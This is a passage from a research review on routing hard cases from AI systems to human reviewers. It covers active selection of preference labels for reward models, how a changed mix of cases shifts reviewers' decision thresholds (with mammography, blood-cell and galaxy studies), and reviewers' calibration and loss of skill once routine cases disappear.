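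They prove that the difference can be large. Their example has d unrelated pairs, one with a small true margin ε and the rest with a true margin of 1. A method that spreads its labels evenly needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², while theirs needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

The proof assumes that a developer can ask about the same pair repeatedly and get an independent answer each time. It also gives misordering a near-tie the same weight as misordering an obvious pair. A developer may care less about near-ties, since choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal answers does little harm, and close pairs reveal little about the scale of the rewards.

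Averaged over 50 runs on Anthropic's conversations, Zhao and Jun's method was consistently more accurate than random selection and four other methods. They trained only a simple scoring layer on top of a fixed 2-billion-parameter model. They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated the answers picked with Zhao and Jun's method higher, though some of the differences were too small to be sure of.

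Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, recommend nearly the opposite. They generate answers to each prompt with 30 language models, then request a label comparing two that are likely to differ greatly in quality. With an AI as the labeller, this matched or beat earlier ways of building preference data with as little as a sixth of the labels. The studies address different decisions, since Zhao and Jun select existing pairs whose order is in doubt, while Melikidze and colleagues decide which two answers to pair. But an escalation rule that sends people only close pairs would leave out most of the comparisons that Melikidze and colleagues found useful for training language models.

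### Why random selection is hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection when a language model trains on its own fresh answers. At each step, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a selection method chose pairs of answers, an AI judge labelled them, and the model trained on them with DPO. The active method first took the prompts on which the model's answers had the highest entropy, meaning the model was least sure what to write. From those, it took the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps.

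Oh and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. To check whether the trained model had lost other abilities, they also measured the change in its average score on seven general tests, in percentage points. The table shows some of their harmlessness results, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Judge | Win rate: random | Win rate: active | General tests: random | General tests: active |
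|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |

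With GPT-5-mini, random selection gave higher win rates than active selection for all three models, but slightly smaller gains on the general tests. With Skywork, a strong reward model, the two methods were about equal. Active selection was clearly better for Gemma-2B with the Beaver and DeBERTa reward models, and for Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa. In these settings, some runs with random selection collapsed. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to nothing, yet the win rate rose above 70%. Active selection prevented such collapses, but with three runs per setting, a single bad run can account for most of the difference between the methods.

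Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with the active method and 9 seconds without it, a roughly 20-fold difference. The extra time is a serious drawback when an AI provides the labels cheaply, but it would matter less if each label took an expert several minutes.

This result may not carry over to escalated cases. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, the labels came from AI judges, and Oh and colleagues tested only one active method on two data sets. That method picks prompts on which the model is uncertain, then the pairs that the model separates most clearly, whereas an escalation rule would send people the pairs that the model separates least clearly. The study shows that a plausible selection method can fail to beat random choice, but it leaves open how well close pairs would have done.

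A method that does well with artificial labels can also lose its advantage with human ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests active selection on simulated control tasks, such as moving a robotic hand. With artificial labels that always favoured the better of two movements, its active method matched or beat the other algorithms on most of 12 tasks. With labels from crowd workers, none of the methods learned the rewards well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection. Disagreement between workers may be the reason, since the method assumes a single labeller.

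### Why the easy pairs have to stay

The successful methods all keep using the easy cases. RLTHF trains on AI-labelled pairs with large margins in every round, and the reward model that can call DeepSeek-R1 still scores most pairs itself. BAL-PM is designed to spread its labels over different prompts. None of these results supports training a reward model only on escalated cases. The experiments on close and hard pairs also suggest keeping the easy cases, since Gao and colleagues obtained better conversational models from the easier half of their data.

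The AI's overall accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the easy pairs. GPT-4o mini's starting accuracy was 2.6 points below GPT-4o's on the conversations and 5.6 points below on the summaries. After people had labelled 10% of the pairs, the gap was 0.4 points on the conversations and had disappeared on the summaries. RLTHF could correct the extra mistakes because most of them were in the pairs it sent to people.

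Mistakes among the easy pairs do more damage because no human label corrects them. On the invented platform, the 60 insults in new slang would all enter the next training set with the same wrong label. Scattered human errors partly cancel out in training, but these 60 labels reinforce one another, so the next model learns more firmly that the slang is harmless.

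## How a changed mix of cases moves reviewers' thresholds

Whether a reviewer calls a borderline message an insult, or a borderline scan a cancer, depends partly on how common insults or cancers seem to be. An escalation rule changes how common they are in the reviewer's queue, so the same person may label the same case differently. The RLTHF experiments could not show this effect because their human labels came from a fixed collection and did not depend on what else was in the batch.

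### Discrimination and the decision threshold

Psychologists analyse yes-or-no judgments with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons a reviewer might miss a positive case (one where the right answer is yes). The reviewer may be unable to tell positive cases from negative ones, or may demand a lot of evidence before saying yes. In the theory, every case gives the reviewer an impression of some strength. Positive cases give stronger impressions on average, but some negative cases give stronger impressions than some positive ones. The reviewer says yes when the impression is stronger than a certain level, called the decision threshold.

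Discrimination, or d′, is the distance between the average positive and the average negative case, in standard deviations. The decision threshold, c, is the reviewer's distance from the midpoint between those averages. Both can be calculated from a reviewer's answers:

d′ = z(share of positives flagged) − z(share of negatives flagged)

c = −½ × [ z(share of positives flagged) + z(share of negatives flagged) ]

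Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A reviewer who flags 84% of positives and 16% of negatives has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. With d′ unchanged, a higher c means fewer false alarms but more misses.

The best threshold depends on the prevalence p and on the costs of the two errors:

best c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

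When 10% of cases are positive, an impression that fits positives and negatives equally well comes from a negative case nine times out of ten. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the reviewer should call that case negative. The table gives the best threshold for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | Best c | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 0 | 84% | 16% |
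| 10% | Same as a false alarm | 1.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 100 times a false alarm | 0 | 84% | 16% |

A reviewer who changes threshold when the mix changes may therefore be acting sensibly. Problems arise when reviewers misjudge the mix, or when a developer pools labels from different mixes as if everyone had applied one standard. Suppose 40% of the messages in the invented platform's queue break the rules in the first round, and retraining lowers this to 20% in the second. With equal costs and a d′ of 2, the best threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Reviewers who adjusted perfectly would label a message with a strength of 0.4 a violation in the first round and harmless in the second, and the training set would contain both labels.

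### Radiologists and rare cancers

People miss more positives when positives are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested for it in a working hospital (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session, where prevalence was 50%.

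The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. In the session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. They also wrongly flagged 27% of the normal mammograms in the session, compared with 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance.

These figures imply that c fell from about 0.2 in the clinic to −0.3 in the session. But d′ also rose, from 1.4 to 1.8, which a change of threshold can't explain, so something else about the session probably helped the radiologists. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. They also couldn't control who read which mammogram in the clinic, so they treated the whole practice as one reader. A cleaner experiment would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice if even 10% of their screening patients had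 cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal mammograms.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, made a similar comparison with 758 screening mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Half came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The researchers looked up how radiologists had originally read these mammograms, scattered among thousands of others. Then three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read the 758 as a single list without being told the share of cancers. Two people read each mammogram, as is normal in Swedish screening, and it counted as flagged if either one flagged it. Six weeks later, they read the list again with a commercial AI system's verdicts on screen.

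In medicine, sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these.

| Reading | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 34% | 64% | 96% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Half-cancer list | 59% | 84% | 67% | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| Half-cancer list, with AI verdicts | 46% | 78% | 85% | 0.1 | 1.8 |
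| AI alone | 36% | 69% | 96% | 0.6 | 2.2 |

In the half-cancer list, the threshold fell by about one standard deviation, and the radiologists flagged many more women, both with and without cancer. If nothing else had changed, sensitivity would have risen to about 90% and specificity would have fallen to about 77%. Both figures were lower than that because discrimination also got worse. The most likely reason is that the later readers could not see the earlier mammograms, biopsy history and reported symptoms that the original readers could. The later readers were also different people, and some of them may flag more readily.

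Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised that the list contained many cancers and lowered their thresholds without meaning to. They warn that the same will happen if an AI sends radiologists a list of high-risk mammograms, and that a low-risk list should raise their thresholds. They note that real high-risk lists may rarely contain as many cancers as theirs did.

The AI verdicts partly reversed the shift. An earlier study had set the AI's threshold to match the specificity of the average radiologist in ordinary screening, and the readers moved towards that threshold. This made them more accurate overall, but after discussing the flagged cases they missed 39 cancers they had caught without the AI, and caught only 16 they had missed without it. Showing reviewers a verdict calibrated to the whole caseload could therefore counteract the effect of a skewed queue, but they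 might also adopt the AI's mistakes.

The confounds in these two studies matter less because controlled experiments show the same shift. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets such as tumours, weapons or letters. Thresholds were far higher when targets were rare than when they appeared about half the time (a standardised difference of 1.8). Discrimination did not change consistently, and the shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

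### Why extra votes may not help

Platforms often ask several people to label a case and take the majority answer. This cancels out individual slips, but not the errors caused by a shared threshold, which all go in the same direction.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with data from earlier experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. The students knew what share of each block of images was blasts, and received no feedback after practice. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. The researchers then drew seven answers at random for each image and took the majority verdict. This reduced errors in almost every condition, but it increased the share of blasts missed at 10% prevalence and increased false alarms at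 90%.

The arithmetic is simple if every blast is equally hard and people judge independently. The probability that a majority of three people recognise a blast is:

P(majority correct) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking a majority vote lowers the miss rate if each person misses less than half the time, and raises it if each person misses more than half the time. With seven people, a 30% individual miss rate becomes 13%, while a 60% miss rate becomes 71%. A 51.1% miss rate rises only slightly, to about 52%, but the seven labels cost seven times as much as one.

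Some blasts are much easier to recognise than others. Voting then makes labels more reliable for the easy ones and less reliable for the hard ones, even if the average miss rate falls. A unanimous vote can also be wrong, because seven people who all demand strong evidence will often agree to dismiss a real but faint case. Epping and colleagues later tested ways of shifting the threshold in a field experiment.

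Missing half of the blasts can be rational. By the formula above, the best threshold flags only 46% of positives when prevalence is 10%, d′ is 2 and the two errors are equally serious. But a developer training a cancer detector would rarely consider the two errors equally serious, and the students' labels don't record which threshold the students used.

### When reviewers don't know the mix

Pesenti and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction. They recruited people online to classify 150 galaxy images that Realizable Surrogate, one of the escalation rules in their experiments, had passed to humans. Participants knew that an AI had passed on the images, but not how many of each class to expect, and they weren't told whether their answers were right. The analysis covered 226 people in three groups, whose images were 90%, 50%, or 10% smooth galaxies.

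| Images shown | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Share called smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 57% |
| 50% smooth | 72% | about 78% | 47% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 40% |

The two approximate accuracies and the last column are calculated from the reported averages. People did worst on whichever class filled most of their queue, whereas the prevalence effect would have caused more errors on the rare class. Discrimination was similar in all three groups, so most of the difference came from the threshold. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies demanded more evidence before calling a galaxy smooth.

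The last column shows how far the answers moved towards an even split. If the first group had applied the same threshold as the people with a balanced set, they would have called 67% of their images smooth, but they called only 57% smooth. With that threshold, the third group would have called 27% smooth, but they called 40% smooth.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that this is a form of the test-taker's effect. Students who have answered "C" four times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may doubt a fifth "C", because they expect the right answers to be spread evenly. Participants in the galaxy study may also have expected a balanced set, especially since they had just seen six examples of each class.

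The evidence for this explanation is exploratory. Pesenti and colleagues examined changes from one answer to the other. In the two lopsided groups, these changes were less often right after a long run of identical answers, while the balanced group showed no such decline. However, a decline would appear even if people ignored their previous answers. In the 90% smooth set, long runs are usually runs of "smooth", so the change that ends one is usually to "non-smooth", which is rarely right in that set. If answers were fully independent and had the accuracies in the table, about 64% of changes would be right after a single answer and about 43% after a run of five. The shift in accuracy is well supported, but the analysis of runs provides little evidence about its cause.

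*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments in which people widened a category when examples of it became rare. In the simplest experiment, people judged 1,000 dots, one at a time, as blue or not blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call more purplish dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the change or paid them to stay consistent. The effect also appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

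An escalation queue usually makes a rare class more common, so the reverse effect matters more here. Levari and colleagues tested it only with dots, and found that people became less willing to call a dot blue when blue dots became more common. People in the galaxy study were likewise less willing to use the label that fitted most of their images.

Feedback explains much of the conflict between these results and the prevalence effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment with 51 people, each of whom did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. Blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total. People called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback, as in the original experiment, but fewer when they got feedback, as the prevalence effect predicts.

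Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to behave consistently but use different clues to do so. People without feedback may notice that they rarely say "blue" any more and start saying it more readily, while those with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had already done the version with feedback did not widen the category afterwards.

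The widening effect is weaker in realistic tasks. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested 25 novices and 21 medical professionals on blood-cell images. When blasts fell from 50% to 20% of the images, both groups raised their thresholds if they received feedback, though the professionals raised theirs less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly.

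Knowing the mix can take the place of feedback, as this table shows.

| Experiment | What people knew about the mix | Feedback | Threshold for the rarer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, Evans and colleagues | Usual rate in their clinic | No | Higher |
| Blood cells, Epping and colleagues | The exact share | No | Higher |
| Blood cells, Lyu and colleagues | Nothing | Yes | Higher |
| Blood cells, Lyu and colleagues | Nothing | No | No clear change |
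| Coloured dots, Lyu and colleagues | That it could vary | Yes | Higher |
| Coloured dots, Lyu and colleagues | That it could vary | No | Lower |
| Galaxies, Pesenti and colleagues | Nothing | No | Lower |

A developer therefore can't predict the direction of the shift from the queue's contents alone. Moderators who know that most escalated messages break the rules may condemn borderline ones too readily. Moderators who expect an even split and never learn the outcome may be too lenient. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers that the cases may be unevenly distributed, but did not test this. Telling them could replace one shift with the other, since the students who reviewed the blood-cell images knew the exact share and still missed half of the blasts.

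A threshold can also persist after the mix of cases changes. Participants in the blood-cell experiment had high thresholds after a block with feedback and few blasts. They kept those thresholds for all 120 images of the next block, which had no feedback and equal numbers of blasts and non-blasts. Reviewers who move from an escalation queue to a sample of routine cases may also keep a threshold that is wrong for the new cases.

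### Evidence from breast-screening programmes

If changes in the mix affect reviewers so strongly, the effects should appear in breast screening, where hospitals already use AI to decide how many people read each mammogram. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined five studies of such triage. Recalls for more tests were 11% lower than with conventional reading, and cancer detection was essentially unchanged. This seems to contradict the warning from Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, since radiologists with lower thresholds should recall more women.

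But four of the five studies were simulations. They used radiologists' readings from ordinary screening to calculate what would have happened if an AI had decided some of the cases. The radiologists had made those readings while seeing the usual mix of cases, so the simulations could not detect a shift in their thresholds. Recalls fell in all four. In the fifth, the live Swedish MASAI trial, recalls were slightly higher with AI, at 2.15% against 2.04%, a difference that could easily be chance.

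Other workload studies make the same assumption. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019) estimated that an AI could remove 47% of mammograms from radiologists' lists, along with 7% of the cancers. They assumed radiologists would read the remaining mammograms exactly as before, but noted that the higher prevalence of cancer might raise sensitivity in practice.

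*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a Scottish study of 10,889 women that combined live and simulated uses of AI. In a simulation where the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy, recalls fell by 12.2%, with no loss of cancers found by routine screening. de Vries and colleagues note that the simulation assumes a lighter workload would not change how well people read mammograms.

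In the live part, reviewers re-examined 1,345 mammograms that the AI had flagged but two readers had not recalled. They recalled only 55 of the women (4.1%) and found 11 cancers. Of all the women whose mammograms were re-examined, 0.8% turned out to have cancer, about the same as in the whole screening group, so reviewers had little reason to lower their thresholds.

MASAI provides better evidence because radiologists knew the AI's risk score and worked with the changed lists. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 9 or lower, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, according to epocrates'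 *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups.

Finding more cancers with no more false alarms requires better discrimination, because a lower threshold alone would also increase false alarms. The reported figures imply that discrimination (d′) rose from about 2.8 to 3.0, while the threshold (c) fell only slightly, from about 0.8 to 0.7. These values describe the whole procedure, including the AI's marks, so they don't show how the radiologists' own thresholds changed. But they rule out a large net rise in false alarms like the one in the half-cancer list.

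One reason is that triage changes prevalence much less than a laboratory set does. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues report how an earlier version of the same AI distributed cancers across its scores. Suppose ordinary screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, distributed across the scores in the same way. For a d′ of 2, the formula gives the following changes in the best threshold. The weights given to the two errors don't affect these changes as long as the weights stay the same.

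| Mammograms on the list | Prevalence | Change in best c |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6% | 0 |
| Scores 1 to 9 | 0.2% | +0.6 |
| Scores 6 to 10 | 1.1% | −0.3 |
| Score 10 only | 4.4% | −1.0 |
| Half-cancer laboratory set | 50% | −2.6 |

People also seem to adjust their thresholds less than they should according to the formula. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the threshold fell by about 1.0, while the formula gives 2.6. If radiologists adjusted in the same proportion on a list of score-10 mammograms, their threshold would fall by about 0.4. Starting from the original screening figures in that study, this would raise sensitivity from 64% to about 77% and lower specificity from 96% to about 91%. A realistic queue should therefore shift thresholds less than the laboratory did, but still enough to matter.

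Triage can also reduce recalls in ways that hide a shift in radiologists' thresholds. A mammogram with one reader has one fewer chance of a false alarm, and a mammogram that nobody reads has none. In Denmark, where one region uses AI routinely, de Vries and colleagues report that recalls fell by 20.5% while detection rose by about 1 cancer per 1,000 women. Even if radiologists there had become quicker to flag high-risk mammograms, a drop in recalls from low-risk ones could have outweighed the increase. In MASAI too, a lower threshold for score-10 mammograms could have cancelled out a higher threshold for the rest. To detect such a shift, a hospital would need to compare how often its radiologists flag healthy women within each risk group before and after the AI starts sorting the lists.

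## Reviewers' confidence and skill when routine cases disappear

A hospital or platform can ask reviewers how sure they are of each decision, for instance to choose which escalated cases need a second opinion. This works only if their confidence matches their accuracy. Confidence can stop matching accuracy when the routine cases disappear, even if the reviewers judge exactly as they did before. They may also lose skills they practiced on the routine cases, although the evidence for that is weaker.

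### Calibration and the hard–easy effect

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, call a person well calibrated if 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. A simpler measure compares averages:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 messages with an average confidence of 80% and gets 65 right. The reviewer is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A platform that relied on that confidence would expect 20 errors but get 35.

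People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in 1977. In their data, overconfidence changed to underconfidence on tests where people got roughly 75–80% of the answers right.

For the 1980 experiment, they used 500 questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities has more people. They set the difficulty in advance by assuming that a question is harder when the two populations, distances or dates are closer together. Participants got 81.4% of the easier half right and 57.8% of the harder half. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then measured how far confidence followed this change:

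sensitivity = (confidence on easy − confidence on hard) / (share right on easy − share right on hard)

A sensitivity of 1 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy does. Sensitivity averaged 0.37 for people with no training and 0.60 for eight experts who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. But the experts overcorrected, averaging 68% confidence when they were right 75% of the time.

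Another group had taken 3 or 11 training sessions with feedback on their calibration. Their confidence was close to their accuracy overall, but their sensitivity was only 0.30. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that this group may have been well calibrated only because the test happened to be about as difficult as their training. If so, reviewers who learn to be calibrated on an escalation queue may be underconfident when they return to routine cases.

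### How much of the effect comes from selection and scoring

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that experimenters create much of the overconfidence by choosing unusually tricky questions. For example, someone who doesn't know the populations of two cities may guess that the more famous one is larger. If this works for 80% of all pairs of cities, 80% confidence is reasonable. The same person will look overconfident on a quiz with many pairs in which the smaller city is more famous.

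Other psychologists replied that random samples of questions produce less overconfidence only because the questions are easier. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed studies that used two-choice questions. They found a difference in overconfidence between representative and selected questions that difficulty alone could not explain.

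Juslin and colleagues also identify two problems with the scoring. The first is that the confidence scale runs only from 50% to 100%. Someone who is guessing should say 50%, so any error in reporting raises the figure, while someone who is certain should say 100%, so any error lowers it. People guess more often on hard tests and are certain more often on easy ones, so random reporting errors alone produce some overconfidence on hard tests and some underconfidence on easy ones.

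The second problem is that the share of right answers is used both to measure difficulty and to calculate the overconfidence score. Suppose someone has a 75% chance of being right on every question and always reports 75% confidence. On a lucky test they get 85% right and look underconfident by 10 points, and on an unlucky one they get 65% right and look overconfident by 10. The unlucky test also looks harder, although the two are equally difficult. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for both problems, the hard–easy effect almost vanished.

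Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, works out when the effect will appear. The derivation assumes a person who has an accurate sense of their chance t of being right on each question, but reports it with some random error. Across tests of limited length, the hard–easy effect will appear if:

variance of the reporting error < average of t × (1 − t)

If t is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the right-hand side is 0.167. Estimates of the error variance from real experiments lie between 0.015 and 0.03, so nearly everyone should show the effect. Even a person who reports their chances perfectly should show it, so the effect alone is not evidence of bias in human judgment.

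The luck in Merkle's argument matters less in a large sample. If a reviewer is right 75% of the time, chance typically moves the share of right answers by about 6 points in a set of 50 messages, but by only 1.4 points in a set of 1,000. A manager who compares reviewers on 50 messages each may mistake bad luck for overconfidence, but luck can't explain a large gap between confidence and accuracy over a whole queue. Luck also can't explain the 1980 results, because Lichtenstein and Fischhoff set the difficulty beforehand. But their confidence scale started at 50%, so errors in reporting confidence near the ends of the scale may have made people look less sensitive to difficulty than they were.

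### Why a calibrated reviewer can look overconfident on escalated cases

An escalation queue resembles a quiz full of tricky questions, except that the cases were selected because the AI was unsure about them. Suppose a reviewer who sees every message reports 90% confidence on 1,000 of them and is right on 900, which is perfect calibration. The reviewer is right on 75 of the 100 messages the AI is unsure about, and on 825, or 92%, of the other 900.

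The platform then lets the AI decide the 900 alone. The reviewer judges the remaining 100 as before, and is now 90% confident but right only 75% of the time. The AI's doubt indicated that these cases were harder, but the reviewer's confidence did not reflect that.

The table gives a rough estimate of this gap on the invented platform, where people are right on 97% of routine messages and 75% of escalated ones. It assumes that a reviewer's average confidence equals their accuracy over all 10,000 messages, and that their confidence changes by 0.37 percentage points for each percentage-point change in accuracy, as it does for untrained people.

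| | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 94.8% | 94.8% | 0 |
| Routine messages | 97.0% | 95.6% | −1.4 points |
| Escalated messages | 75.0% | 87.5% | +12.5 points |

The 0.37 comes from quiz questions and may be too low for reviewers, who also know the AI found these messages difficult. But some gap will appear whenever their confidence falls less than their accuracy.

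A manager who measured calibration before and after the AI took over the routine messages could wrongly conclude that the reviewers had become worse. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn against ranking people by calibration without accounting for difficulty. The manager should therefore compare reviewers on the same cases, or at least on equally hard ones.

The mismatch still matters for decisions about the queue. If the platform skips the second opinion whenever a reviewer is 90% sure, it should base that rule on how often such answers are right for escalated messages, not for messages in general.

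People who misjudge their own accuracy can also divide work poorly with an AI. Gupta and colleagues (2019) ran experiments in which either the AI or the person chose which cases to hand over to the other. The two together outperformed the AI alone only when the AI chose. People tried to follow the strategy the researchers gave them, but they could not tell which cases they were likely to get right.

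### What happens to skill without routine practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more lasting danger in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who then have to take over mainly when something unusual has gone wrong. Handling these problems requires more skill than normal running, but skills fade without use, and automation has removed the daily work that maintained them. Bainbridge added that the operators of the time had learned by running plants manually, and that their successors would not have this experience.

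Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to reviewers of escalated cases. Her operators spent most of their time watching, whereas these reviewers practise difficult decisions all day. But they lose regular contact with ordinary cases, which may be how they learned to recognise unusual ones. New reviewers might never have that contact.

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, point out that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and can attend to other parts. They think this becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the abilities needed when the tool fails or misleads. They recommend regularly working with the AI switched off and measuring performance separately with and without it.

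### The colonoscopy studies

Their letter responds to a study of doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. After its introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on.

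The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

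But other changes at the centres could explain it. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture, and the doctors may have worked faster. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

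The examinations with AI are another reason for caution, because they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% that doctors had found without AI a few months earlier. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. The doctors may have become less thorough whether the AI was on or off, but a change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern. In a reply printed alongside the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń's team describes the study as a source of hypotheses and calls for trials to test whether the effect is real.

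A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had found many adenomas before the AI arrived continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

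This study has weaknesses too. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, points out that it covers a single centre and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The patients were also imperfectly matched. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team's response, attributes this gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether AI assistance erodes this skill.

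Neither study tests what happens when routine cases disappear. The doctors still examined every patient in full, and the AI only marked things for them to look at. If they lost skill, it was probably because they came to rely on those marks. Reviewers of escalated cases may get no such help, and their risk of losing skill comes from no longer seeing routine cases.

### When the AI passes people cases that suit them

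In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) found that people did better and felt more capable when an AI chose their cases. 196 people each classified 20 distorted photographs of things such as bears and boats. One group received a random selection. Two other groups received images that the AI had passed to them, but only one knew about the AI's role.

| Group | Images classified correctly | Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
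|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 67.1% | 4.63 | 3.35 |
| Images from the AI, people informed | 84.5% | 5.29 | 3.65 |
| Images from the AI, people not informed | 83.7% | 5.37 | 3.62 |

The AI would have been right on only 60% of the images it passed to people. When people decided those images, the combined accuracy on the whole test set was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone.

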